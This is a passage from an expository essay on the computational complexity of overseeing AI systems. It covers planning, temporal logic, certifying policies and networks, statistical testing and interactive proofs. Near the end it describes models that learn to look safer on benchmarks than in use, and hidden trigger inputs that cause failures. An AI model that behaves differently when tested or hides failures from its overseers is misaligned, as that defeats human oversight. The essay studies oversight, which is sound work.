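The two results for consequentialism are compatible, because PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME and no known general method solves PSPACE-complete problems substantially faster than exponential time. The results for deontology probably differ because they concern different problems. Reynolds analysed what it takes to meet a condition, while Lindner and colleagues analysed what it takes to judge a finished plan whose actions already have moral values. An agent that has to work out whether an act violates a duty,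 or find an act that doesn't, must do more than look up an assigned moral value.

An experiment by Stenseke and Balkenius shows how much the computation needed to choose an action depends on work done beforehand. Their simulated environment has ten situations, in which each possible action has a consequence worth between −40 and +40. One algorithm tries every action in a situation and then chooses the best. Another takes the first action it finds with a positive value. A third searches like the first, then stores the result as a rule of the form "in this situation, do this". Over 300 rounds of decisions, the algorithm with stored rules reached the same optimal values as the exhaustive one with a twentieth of the computation.

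Following the rules took little computation because the algorithm had already done the search. Checking acts against a list of forbidden ones is easy for an overseer for the same reason, except that people may have done that search over centuries. But the experiment can't settle the disagreement about complexity classes, since ten small situations don't show how the required computation grows. The environment also supplied the value of each consequence once the algorithm had tried the action, so the algorithms never had to predict anything.

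### Plans that must work whatever happens

So far the overseer has known the initial state. Suppose instead that it is unknown and the 60 actions are emergency measures. Each measure works only if certain facts hold on the day, at most three per measure, such as the road being open, the power being on and the night shift having arrived. The overseer wants a list that breaks none of the "not both" rules and is broad enough that, whichever facts hold, at least one measure on it works. This goal test replaces the target of 20 actions.

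With 30 uncertain facts, there are 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) possible days. A single day on which every measure on the list fails proves that the list is inadequate. A measure fails if at least one of its facts is false, so finding such a day means satisfying a 3-SAT formula with one clause for each measure. Checking a single list is therefore coNP-complete.

Finding a list is harder still. The question now has the form "Is there a list such that, for every day, some measure on it works?" A list is no longer a certificate in the sense of NP, because the overseer can't check it quickly. This kind of question belongs to the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, a ladder of complexity classes that theorists build by alternating "there exists" and "for every". NP is the first level for questions that begin with "there exists", and coNP is the first level for questions that begin with "for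 every". Each further level adds another alternation, always over objects of polynomial length and with a quick test at the end. Theorists write Σ₂ᵖ for the second-level class whose questions have the form

there exists y such that, for every z, T(x, y, z) holds,

where T is a test that takes polynomial time. In the example, y is the list and z is the day.

The pair rules alone make the problem complete for Σ₂ᵖ. A standard complete problem asks whether we can set some variables so that a formula is true however an opponent sets the rest. The formula joins terms with "or", and each term joins up to three literals with "and". We create one measure for each term. Two measures conflict if their terms require opposite values of a variable that we control. The opponent's variables become the facts about the day. A permitted list then never requires opposite values of our variables, so we can set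 them as the list requires. If every day has at least one measure on the list that works, this setting makes the formula true whatever the opponent does. Conversely, if we have a winning setting, the measures whose terms agree with it form such a list.

The hierarchy lies inside PSPACE. If P = NP, it collapses to P, because a fast algorithm could answer the innermost question, then the next one out, and so on. Most theorists believe every level is larger than the one below it, but nobody has proved this.

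If each day has a known probability, the overseer might accept a list that works with at least some stated probability. Checking this exactly means comparing the number of good days with a threshold, which corresponds to a different class, *PP* ("probabilistic polynomial time"). PP contains the problems where the answer is "yes" when more than half of all possible guesses pass a quick test, and it includes all of NP and coNP. Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that a polynomial-time algorithm that can look up answers to a PP-complete problem could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy.

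An overseer who can accept an estimate has an easier job. Simulating a thousand days gives the success rate to within about three percentage points, 95% of the time, however many facts are uncertain. This fails when the harm is rare. If a list leads to disaster on one day in a million, a thousand simulated days have only about a 0.1% chance of including a disaster.

### Rules about what happens over time

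Many rules concern the order of events, such as "never open the valve before closing the hatch". *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a language for writing such rules exactly. It adds operators such as "next", "until", "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The valve rule becomes "the valve stays shut until the hatch closes", with an extra clause for the case where the hatch never closes.

A computer can check a finished log against an LTL rule by working backwards from the last step. At each step, it records which parts of the rule hold. For example, "A until B" holds at a step if B holds there, or if A holds there and "A until B" holds at the next step. A log of a million steps and a rule with 20 parts need a table of 20 million entries, which a computer can fill very quickly.

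In *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, Grandi, Lorini and Parker (2023) use this language to express moral values, which they rank by priority. In their example, a childcare robot, Rob, shares toys between two children, Adam and Beth. The most important value is that each child ends up with at least one toy. The next is that nobody ever takes a toy from anyone else, and the last is that both children end up with the same number. If Rob starts with two toys, he can satisfy all the values by giving one to each child. If he has only one toy, he can't satisfy them all, and under this ranking he should give it to one of the children. If equality came first and having a toy came last, he should keep it.

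Two of these values concern outcomes, and the one about taking toys concerns acts. All of them can be tested quickly on a finished plan. Comparing two given plans takes polynomial time, because the overseer can simulate both and compare the values they satisfy, starting with the most important. But testing that no better plan exists is PSPACE-complete. An overseer can therefore quickly check whether a plan improves on current practice, but checking whether it is the best possible may require searching the whole space of plans.

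Grandi and colleagues also show that comparing two given plans becomes computationally hard when other agents' behaviour is unknown. If Rob judges each of his plans by the worst that could happen, he has to consider everything the children might do, including Adam blocking his every move while Beth rearranges the toys as badly as possible. The comparison is then PSPACE-complete, as it is if he judges each plan by the best that could happen. Deciding whether Rob could be to blame for violating a given value is also PSPACE-complete, because it depends on what he or the others could have done instead.

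Instead of one log, an overseer may have a model of the system that describes all its possible states and the moves between them. Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved in 1985 that checking whether every run of such a model obeys an LTL rule is PSPACE-complete. The check is more practical than this suggests, because its running time grows in proportion to the size of the model and exponentially only in the length of the rule, and most rules are short. The model itself is hard to obtain because the number of states doubles with every on/off component. A trained neural network doesn't come with a convenient model like this, and certifying the network directly is a separate problem.

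The corresponding finding problem, *synthesis*, is to build a system that obeys the rule whatever its surroundings do. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that this problem is complete for 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in time 2 to the power 2^p(n), where p is a polynomial. For some rules, even the smallest system that obeys them has doubly exponentially many states.

### Finding adds one "there exists"

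The table compares the complexity of checking and finding permitted behaviour for the kinds of behaviour described above. A plan is "short" if its length is at most polynomial in the size of the planning task. Apart from the entries in P, each problem is complete for its class.

| Behaviour and requirement | Checking | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Short plan from a known start | P | NP |
| Plan of any length from a known start | P, measured by the length of the plan | PSPACE |
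| Short plan that must work from every possible start | coNP | Σ₂ᵖ |
| Short plan that must succeed with a stated probability | PP | NP^PP |
| Log that must obey an LTL rule | P | PSPACE |
| System that must obey an LTL rule | PSPACE | 2EXPTIME |

Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that finding a classical plan of any length is PSPACE-complete. Chitta Baral, Vladik Kreinovich and Raúl Trejo established the Σ₂ᵖ result for planning when the starting state is unknown in 2000. Michael Littman, Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk established the results for plans that involve chance in 1998. NP^PP is like NP, except that the algorithm checking the certificate may also consult an oracle for PP.

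In the rows for short plans, checking means deciding whether a given plan y passes some test, and finding means deciding whether there exists a y that passes the same test. If the test is quick, finding is in NP. If the test contains a "for every", finding is on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and if the test counts outcomes, finding is in NP^PP. In all these cases finding is believed to be harder than checking, but checking is easy only in the first, and the gap helps an overseer only if the overseer has enough computing power to check.

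The do-no-harm principle follows the same pattern. Judging whether a plan is permissible is coNP-complete. Deciding whether a short permissible plan exists is in Σ₂ᵖ, because the question has the form "there exists a plan such that, for every subset of its actions, leaving that subset out does not prevent the harm".

In *Moral Planning*, Benninger (2018) built a program that searches for such plans. It extends A*, a standard search method that explores the partial plans with the lowest estimated total cost first, by adding a penalty for each bad fact that the agent could have prevented by leaving out one or more actions. Calculating this penalty directly requires simulating every subset of the actions so far, and 30 actions have over a billion subsets. An improved version stores the state that each subset leads to, so each new action requires only one more step per subset, but the number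 of subsets still doubles with each action. Benninger also tries a penalty that takes less computation because it counts all bad facts, whether or not the agent caused them. This penalty can guide the search, but the program still has to run the full check before it accepts a plan.

The program can't simply discard a partial plan that does avoidable harm, because a later action may undo the harm. A search for permitted lists, by contrast, can discard a list as soon as it contains a forbidden pair.

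For utilitarian and Asimovian rules, the extra "there exists" does not change the complexity class. Finding a permissible short plan is in PSPACE, like the check, because a computer can check the short plans one at a time, reusing the same memory. An overseer with a machine that can solve any PSPACE-complete problem efficiently could also use it to find the plan, and would have little need for a stronger system to propose one.

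The rows about plans of any length and about systems don't fit the pattern because the plan or system that has to exist may be enormous. When the smallest system that obeys a rule has doubly exponentially many states, nobody can write it out as a short certificate for the overseer.

### Plans too long to read

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle shows that a small task can require a very long plan. It has three pegs and a stack of disks on one of them, with the largest at the bottom. The goal is to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one.

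With 20 disks, the puzzle fits easily into the planning model. It has 20 variables, one for each disk's peg, and 120 actions, six for each disk, since a disk can move between any two pegs in either direction. A disk can move only if every smaller disk is on the remaining peg.

In the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, the largest disk can't move until the other 19 are on the spare peg. After its last move, all 19 have to move again to join it. The smallest number of moves for n disks is therefore M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1. This gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1, so 20 disks need 1,048,575 moves. Someone who checked one move per second without a break would need about 12 days.

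A computer can check a million moves almost instantly, but each disk added to the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves to check. With 64 disks, the shortest legal plan has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ moves, and a computer checking a billion moves per second would take about 585 years. The checking time is linear in the length of the plan but exponential in the number of disks. A plan can therefore be too long to serve as a short certificate, which is why planning without a length limit is PSPACE-complete instead of NP-complete.

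Checking at random doesn't solve the problem either. If exactly one of the 1,048,575 moves is illegal, an overseer who inspects a thousand of them has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

Finding the plan is easy here. A short program can generate it by moving all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moving the largest disk, and then moving the others on top of it, using the same method for each smaller stack. The system could give the overseer this program instead of the million moves. A short proof by induction then shows that the program never makes an illegal move. The overseer can also jump to any point in the plan, because the disk that moves at step k depends only on how many times 2 divides k. For example, 2 divides 700,000 exactly five times, so step 700,000 moves the sixth-smallest disk.

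This works because the puzzle is regular. If a system instead submits an arbitrary program that uses a polynomial amount of memory, deciding whether all the moves it generates are legal is itself PSPACE-complete. The program describes the plan briefly enough to submit, but an overseer with no proof that the program is correct may still have to run it to the end. The overseer can avoid this if it can question the system about the computation in a way that exposes false answers.

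## Checking everything a system might do

So far the overseer has judged one behaviour at a time. A developer who wants to release a system without watching everything it does needs to know that permitted(x, S(x)) holds for every situation x. In the running example, S could be a program that reads any set of 150 forbidden pairs and returns a list of actions. The developer would then need to know that S never returns a list containing a forbidden pair, whichever 150 pairs it reads.

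This is a claim that no violation exists. A single set of rules on which S goes wrong refutes it, and anyone can confirm the violation by running S once and doing 150 look-ups. Proving the claim requires ruling out a violation in each of more than 10²²⁰ sets of rules. This is sometimes easy. For example, a reader can see from the text of a program that always returns the empty list that it never breaks a rule. But a true claim of this kind need not have a short proof, and nobody knows a method that quickly certifies every safe system.

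### A policy with a formula inside

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) gives a short proof that certifying that a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. A policy here is a function from m-bit strings to outputs, and it is perfectly safe if none of the 2ᵐ possible inputs leads to an unsafe output.

The problem is in coNP because a single unsafe input proves that the answer is "no", and the overseer can check this proof by running the policy on that input.

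To show that the problem is coNP-complete, Yao starts from the problem of recognising a *tautology*, a formula that is true under every setting of its variables. Recognising tautologies is coNP-complete because a formula is a tautology exactly when no setting satisfies its negation. Given any formula with m variables, Yao builds a policy that reads its m input bits as a setting of those variables. The policy returns the empty list if the setting makes the formula true, and two conflicting actions if it makes the formula false. The policy is therefore safe on every input exactly when the formula is a tautology.

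For example, "(a and b) or (not a) or (not b)" is true under all four settings, so it produces a safe policy. If we drop the last term, the policy breaks a rule when a is true and b is false.

A fast method for determining whether any given policy is safe could therefore also determine quickly whether any given formula is a tautology. If NP and coNP differ, as most theorists believe, then in any proof system whose proofs can be checked quickly, some safe policies have no short proof of safety.

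This worst-case result applies to policies that somebody has built around a formula, and it doesn't establish how hard it is to certify policies produced by training. Yao replies that worst cases are the right standard for advanced AI, because a capable system with the wrong goals would look for edge cases and exploit them. That is a good reason to care about rare failures, but it doesn't show that a trained system contains anything like a hard formula.

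### Tolerating a few failures

Yao claims that the result also holds for an overseer who accepts a small failure rate, meaning the share of the 2ᵐ inputs on which the policy is unsafe. The lowest possible rate above zero is 2⁻ᵐ, so a policy can meet a tolerance below 2⁻ᵐ only by never failing. The proof still works for such a tolerance, but only because the overseer is still requiring the policy to be safe on every input.

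The proof covers a tolerance of one in a billion only for inputs of up to 29 bits, although Yao says that this tolerance "falls squarely within this intractable region" for any sufficiently complex system. The lowest failure rate above zero is about 1.9 in a billion for 29-bit inputs and 0.93 in a billion for 30-bit inputs, and longer inputs put the tolerance further outside the region that the proof covers. There are about 537 million 29-bit inputs, which a computer testing a million per second would get through in nine minutes.

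Yao also offers a general theorem that extends impossibility results from perfect safety to every non-zero tolerance. Its proof treats the policies that meet a loose tolerance as a subset of those that meet a stricter one, when the reverse is true. The theorem is also hard to reconcile with an experiment in the same paper. Yao sampled 50,000 random linear policies and found that 186 (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. If the policies within that tolerance had measure zero, as the theorem implies, a random sample should contain none.

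Checking can still be hard at larger tolerances if the overseer needs to know exactly whether the failure rate is within the tolerance, say one in a billion. We can build a policy that already fails on as many inputs as the tolerance allows, and fails on more exactly when some setting of the variables makes a given formula false. From an exact verdict, we could then work out whether the formula is a tautology. But few overseers care whether a policy exceeds the tolerance by a single input. They want to tell a negligible failure rate from one well above the tolerance, and the number of random tests this takes doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs.

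### Neural networks

Most systems that developers want to certify are neural networks. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a *ReLU network* has an input that produces an output of a specified kind. A ReLU is a unit that passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Certifying that no input produces such an output is the opposite question, so it is coNP-complete.

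ReLUs can evaluate a logical formula. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, which is what the clause "a or b or c" requires. For a negated variable, we use 1 − b in place of b. The results for all the clauses add up to the number of clauses exactly when the inputs satisfy the whole formula. A few more units check that every input is close to 0 or 1, since a network also accepts values in between.

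Katz and colleagues tested their method on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 ReLUs. Each ReLU either passes on its input or outputs zero, which gives 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. Within one combination the network is linear, so a computer can quickly find a violating input or show that there is none. The method was practical because it didn't have to consider both cases for most of the ReLUs.

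Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reports a more recent result of the same kind. Ayushi Agarwal showed in a 2026 preprint that deciding whether a system has a non-trivial alignment property on every input is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, in which information flows only from input to output. The problem is undecidable for architectures that can run any program.

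Transformers, the networks behind most large language models, are even harder to check in theory, because they read inputs of any length. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) analyses a simplified type with *unique hard attention*. At each position in the text, a layer of this network picks out the one position with the highest score and uses the information there. The paper examines the problem of deciding whether a given network accepts any input at all. An overseer faces the same problem if "accept" means "behave in a forbidden way".

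They prove that the problem is complete for *EXPSPACE*, the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. This result is stronger than the ones about coNP. Theorists have proved that EXPSPACE contains problems outside PSPACE, so no polynomial-time method for this problem can exist, whether or not P equals NP.

The proof depends on how well these networks can count. Suppose the input is a series of numbered blocks, 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111, with a symbol after each number. The network can reject any input in which a number is not one higher than the number before it. With n-bit numbers, the shortest input it accepts has 2ⁿ blocks, while the network grows only polynomially with n. The network can also require many of these sequences, or rows, one after another, and compare each block with the block of the same number in the previous row. Each row can then record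 the memory of a computer with about 2ⁿ cells at one step of its computation. If that computer counts in binary from all zeros to all ones, it takes at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, so the shortest accepted input has at least that many rows.

For n = 10, that is about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ rows. A violation is therefore not always easy to confirm, because nobody could write this one down. The result matters less for a system that accepts, for example, at most a million words. If we limit inputs to a polynomial length, any violation is short enough to check and the problem is in coNP again.

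Bergsträßer and colleagues also show that deciding whether two of these networks accept the same inputs is EXPSPACE-complete. A developer who has certified one version of a network therefore has no general shortcut for showing that an updated version behaves identically. The analysis leaves open how far these results extend to the softer attention in real language models, which blends information from many positions. Tools for verifying feed-forward networks have improved a great deal over the last decade, but verifying transformers is still largely infeasible.

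### Programs with no time limit

If the system can run any program for any length of time, certification is impossible in general, as we saw with the rule that forbids action 17. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used the same kind of construction to argue that no algorithm can always tell whether a sufficiently powerful AI system will cause harm.

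Henry Gordon Rice had proved a far more general result in 1953, now known as *Rice's theorem*. Every non-trivial property of what programs compute is undecidable, where non-trivial means that some programs have the property and others lack it. Suppose that a program that runs forever and produces nothing has the property, and that a program g lacks it. Given any program h, we can build a new program that first runs h, hiding its output, and then behaves like g. If h never finishes, the new program produces nothing and has the property. If h finishes, the new program behaves like g and lacks it. We could therefore use a test for the property to determine whether h finishes. If the program that produces nothing lacks the property instead, the same argument works with the roles swapped.

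The theorem applies to what a program does, not to its text. For example, an algorithm can count the states in a machine's description to decide whether there are at most 100 (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*).

For the rule "never perform the forbidden action", *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that no system of machine-checkable proofs covers every safe program without also covering an unsafe one. Anyone can confirm a violation by running the program up to the step where it performs the action. If every safe program, and no unsafe one, had a proof of safety, an overseer could search for a violation and a proof at the same time, and one of them would always turn up. The overseer could then decide every case, which is impossible.

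Other rules are harder to check because neither obeying nor breaking them always leaves finite evidence. One example is the rule that a program must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it receives. Two reports that match so far may still differ later, and if one is shorter, the program may only be producing it more slowly. Another example is the rule that every request must eventually get an answer.

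One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open question when Pérez-Acle wrote. The program passed every test of up to a million steps.

Such programs seem to be rare unless somebody designs them. Pérez-Acle ran 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and found that 1.6% of those the simulation could classify were unsafe. A test of eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, but a test of 128 steps caught all the unsafe programs of every length. The programs were random strings of simple instructions, so we can't infer from these results how often an AI system's own programs would delay a violation.

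In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) claims a limit that would apply even to single behaviours. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan writes the situation, the behaviour and the policy as one string x, and proves that for large enough n, a sound formal theory cannot prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy and has complexity above n". If it could, a short program could search all possible proofs for the first one of such a statement and print its x. That program needs only a fixed number of bits plus roughly log n bits to specify n, so x would have complexity far below n, contradicting the statement.

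The theorem shows that a verifier can't prove compliance and high complexity together. This doesn't imply Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant behaviour above some level of complexity. Proving high complexity is impossible by itself, as Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974, but proving compliance may still be easy. For example, if we draw a huge number of forbidden pairs at random, the resulting string almost certainly has high complexity, but we can still prove that a list is permitted by looking up each pair.

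As a remedy, Hasan recommends that each behaviour come with its own proof of compliance. This is sensible, but it would not help if the conclusion were true, because the complex behaviours would then have no proofs.

### Designs that are easier to certify

The undecidability results apply when the overseer must check any program it is given. A developer can instead build systems that can be checked.

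*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) proposes AI models that always halt. A computer can in principle decide whether such a model is aligned by running it to the end. The proposal doesn't claim that these models would be aligned.

Gumbau Mezquita objects that such an answer covers one finite system at one moment. An AI system that rewrites itself may become a different system, and no algorithm can always predict whether a property will survive the change. Gumbau Mezquita also cites Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can always decide whether a logical statement holds in every finite structure. The theorem matters if we want one certificate for computers of every size. An overseer of a particular computer doesn't need such a certificate, and could require a new check before every modification.

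The amount of computation required is a more serious problem for this proposal. With a limit of T steps, the overseer can always check a program by running it for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can do much better in the worst case. A program can run the checker on its own text and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answers early enough for the program to act within the limit, its answer is wrong. Limiting memory doesn't make the check fast either, since a program with 100 bits of memory can pass through about 1.3 × 10³⁰ states.

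Other designs avoid this problem by rejecting some safe programs. Suppose a program can perform an action only by naming it in its text. An overseer who rejects every program that mentions action 17 can then be sure that no accepted program performs it. This is consistent with Rice's theorem, because the test also rejects programs that mention action 17 but never perform it. Pérez-Acle gives the real example of the eBPF verifier, which lets a program extend the core of an operating system only if the verifier can prove the program safe.

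How many safe models a strict test rejects depends on the test. Pérez-Acle applied the simplest strict test, which accepts only models with no forbidden action anywhere, to all possible small models of a certain kind. The test accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

In the running example, we can certify a whole system because single lists are quick to check. We let any system propose a list, then add a short program that compares the list with the 150 rules and replaces it with the empty list if it contains a forbidden pair. We can prove that the combined system never breaks a rule on any input by reading only the short program. The network that proposes the lists can be as large and hard to understand as we like.

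This proof covers the permission rule but not the goal test, so a bad network could still produce only empty lists. The design also depends on having complete rules and a quick check. Under the do-no-harm principle, judging a single plan is coNP-complete, so the added program might take far too long. The added program also can't always be simple, because cryptographic assumptions imply that checkers much weaker than a system can't always screen out its harmful inputs or outputs. Großmann attributes this result to Sarah Ball and colleagues.

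### What clean tests can show

An overseer who can't prove that a system never fails can still estimate how often it fails. Suppose the system fails on a fraction ε of the situations it meets in use. The chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − ε)ⁿ. To bring this chance down to 5%, we need

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε),

which is close to 3/ε when ε is small. After that many clean tests, the overseer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below ε.

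| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Time at one test per second |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| One in a million | 3 million | 35 days |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

As with the simulated days, these numbers don't depend on how many situations are possible, so allowing a fixed tolerance makes the overseer's problem much easier than demanding perfection.

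Very low failure rates still take a lot of testing to establish. Yao calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions per second, with a failure rate of one in a billion, would fail about every 11.6 days. Running three billion tests at that speed takes about 35 days, or three times the average wait for a failure. The same ratio holds for any rate, so an overseer who wants to rule out failures that happen once in a century of use needs the equivalent of three centuries of testing without a failure. Running many copies of the system at once can shorten the wait, but it doesn't reduce the number of tests. If the developer changes the system to fix a failure, the count has to start again, because the earlier tests were of a different system.

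A low failure rate may also not be low enough. Großmann points out that even a very small rate produces many failures in a system that people use millions of times. At 100 million uses per day, a rate of one in a million means about 100 failures a day.

All of this assumes the tests are a fair sample of the situations the system will meet. A test set from last year may leave out situations that have arisen since. An attacker can break the assumption completely. Suppose a system misbehaves only when its input contains one particular string of 60 bits. Three billion random tests have about a one in 380 million chance of including that string, but anyone who knows it can trigger the failure every time. Yao uses a similar construction to prove that for any finite set of tests, some policy passes them all and still fails catastrophically on another input.

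A system may also behave differently when it is being tested. Großmann cites an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) trained models on texts that describe evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that knowing how it is tested can make a model look safer than it is. If a system can tell a test from real use, even a perfect test record is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

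### The overseer has to search

With a single list, the system had to find the list and the overseer only had to check it. To certify a whole system, the overseer has to look for a situation x in which S(x) breaks a rule, and may have to search an enormous space, so the overseer now has the harder task.

When the inputs are short and the rule is quick to check, the overseer can still confirm a violation easily, so it can let anyone look for one. Hired testers, competitors and other AI systems can all submit inputs on which they say S fails. The overseer doesn't have to trust them, because it can run S on each input and do the look-ups itself.

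A search can also find rare failures that random testing would almost certainly miss. A searcher who can read the program may notice the comparison with a 60-bit string and try that string at once. Such failures matter most if an attacker, or the system itself, is looking for them.

But a search that finds nothing is as hard to interpret as a claim that no permitted list exists, because the searcher may be too weak or may have withheld what it found. The overseer can use planted answers here too, by adding known violations to a copy of the system and counting how many the searcher reports. If it reports 95 out of 100, we have some reason to trust it when it reports none in the original. But the planted violations may be easier to find than the real ones, particularly if the real ones were hidden by a system much more capable than the searcher.

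There is no general formula for how confident an overseer should be in the result of a search, although there is one for the failure rate from random tests. To be certain that no violation exists, the overseer needs a proof. The system's developer may not have one, and a written proof may be too long for anyone to read. But an overseer who can question a powerful prover may not need to read the proof.

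## Proofs supplied by the system being checked

The system can prove that a permitted list of 20 actions exists by handing over the list. No known kind of short written proof always works for showing that no such list exists. But an overseer can also ask the system questions it could not have predicted, and check whether the answers are consistent with each other.

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced *interactive proofs* in 1985, and László Babai proposed a similar idea in the same year. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted *prover* makes a claim. A *verifier* with limited computing power makes random choices as it exchanges messages with the prover, then accepts or rejects the claim. In oversight, the prover is the AI system and the verifier is the overseer. The protocol has to meet two conditions.

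- *Completeness*: if the claim is true, a prover that follows the protocol convinces the verifier every time.
- *Soundness*: if the claim is false, no prover, however powerful, convinces the verifier with a probability above some small δ.

The verifier can reduce δ by repeating the protocol. If δ is 1/3, the probability that a false claim passes all of 20 independent runs is about one in 3.5 billion.

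Without the overseer's random choices, interactive proofs would cover only the problems in NP. The prover could predict every question and write out the whole exchange beforehand, and the overseer could check the transcript like any other certificate.

### Checking a total without adding it up

The *sum-check protocol*, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed around 1990, lets an overseer check a sum that it could never add up itself. Suppose there are three actions and two rules, "not both 1 and 2" and "not both 2 and 3". Let x₁ be 1 if a set contains action 1 and 0 if it doesn't, and likewise for x₂ and x₃. The polynomial

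(1 − x₁x₂)(1 − x₂x₃)

is 1 if the set obeys both rules and 0 otherwise. Adding up its values for all eight sets therefore counts the permitted ones. There are five: the empty set, the three single actions, and actions 1 and 3 together.

The polynomial also has a value when x₁ is 4, although no set contains an action four times. The protocol relies on such values. It does all arithmetic modulo a prime number so that it has a finite range of numbers to draw from. We use 101, so 101 counts as 0 and −1 is the same as 100.

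The system claims that the total is 5, and the check proceeds as follows.

1. The system leaves x₁ open as an unknown X and adds up the polynomial over all values of x₂ and x₃. The two terms with x₂ = 0 contribute 2, and the two with x₂ = 1 contribute 1 − X, so the system sends 3 − X. The overseer confirms that the values at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to the claimed total, since 3 + 2 = 5. It then draws a random number for x₁, say 4. Because 3 − 4 = −1, the system now has to show that the remaining sum with x₁ = 4 is −1.
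2. The system leaves x₂ open and adds up over x₃, which gives (1 − 4X)(2 − X), or 2 − 9X + 4X². The values at 0 and 1 are 2 and −3, which add up to −1 as required. The overseer draws 3 for x₂, where this polynomial is 11.
3. The system leaves x₃ open and sends −11 + 33X. The values at 0 and 1 are −11 and 22, which add up to 11. The overseer draws 2 for x₃, which gives 55.
4. The overseer puts 4, 3 and 2 into the original polynomial and gets (1 − 12)(1 − 6) = 55. The numbers match, so it accepts.

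Suppose the system claims that the total is 6. It can't send 3 − X, because the overseer would see that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. It might send the constant 3, since 3 + 3 = 6. But this agrees with 3 − X only at X = 0. When the overseer draws 4, the system has to defend the claim that the remaining sum is 3, although it is really −1.

The system can continue by sending 4 − 9X + 4X², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. At X = 3 this polynomial equals 13 instead of 11. The system can then send −10 + 33X, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 13. At X = 2 this second polynomial equals 56. The overseer calculates 55 from the original polynomial, so it rejects the claim.

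The overseer accepts a false claim only if it happens to draw a number at which a false polynomial agrees with the true one. Two different polynomials of degree k agree at no more than k points. The degrees in the three rounds are at most 1, 2 and 1, so the probability that a false claim goes undetected is at most 4/101, or about 4%. With the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 in place of 101, it is below one in 500 quadrillion.

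The system has to send each polynomial before the overseer reveals the next random number. If the overseer revealed a 4 first, the system could send a false polynomial that has the correct value at 4, and could then compute every later step correctly.

In the running example, the polynomial has 150 factors, one for each rule. To count only lists of exactly 20 actions, we multiply it by a polynomial in x₁ + … + x₆₀ that is 1 when this sum is 20 and 0 when it is any other whole number from 0 to 60. If the total is zero, no permitted list of 20 exists. The overseer receives 60 short polynomials with 3,960 coefficients in all, evaluates the original polynomial once, and has less than a one in 500 trillion chance of accepting a false total. A system that asks the overseer to waive three rules because no permitted list exists can therefore prove that none exists, provided it can compute those polynomials.

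### IP = PSPACE

*IP* is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have interactive proofs with a polynomial-time verifier. Adi Shamir published a proof that IP = PSPACE in 1992.

One direction of the proof, that IP lies inside PSPACE, is fairly simple. A computer with polynomial memory can explore every possible exchange of messages, one at a time, and work out the best chance any prover has of convincing the verifier. This shows whether the claim is true.

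For the other direction, Shamir extended the sum-check idea to games. Suppose each move is a choice between 0 and 1, leading to positions with values a and b. A position has value 1 if the first player wins from it and 0 otherwise. When the second player moves, the first player wins only if both a and b are 1, so the current position's value is ab. When the first player moves, one winning choice is enough, so the value is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

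Each of these products can double the degree of the polynomial, so after 60 moves it could be far too long to send. A simplification by Alexander Shen keeps the degree low by replacing x² with x wherever it appears. This doesn't change the polynomial's value when x is 0 or 1, and an extra round of questions for each replacement checks that the prover has made it correctly.

The theorem covers many of the checks that seemed infeasible for an overseer. Deciding whether a utilitarian may accept a plan is PSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether a program with limited memory ever generates an illegal move. A powerful enough system could prove the answer to either question in a polynomial number of messages, even if the plan has more moves than anyone could read.

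### The cost of producing a proof

The definition of an interactive proof puts no limit on the prover's computing power. In the running example, a system that adds up the 2⁶⁰ combinations directly would take about 36 years at a billion per second. With 120 actions, it would take 4 × 10¹⁹ years. An AI system may be far better at searching than its overseer and still be unable to produce such a proof.

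Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum therefore introduced *doubly-efficient* interactive proofs in 2008. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, use the term for proofs in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier runs in time nearly proportional to the input's length. The proofs must still be sound against a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power.

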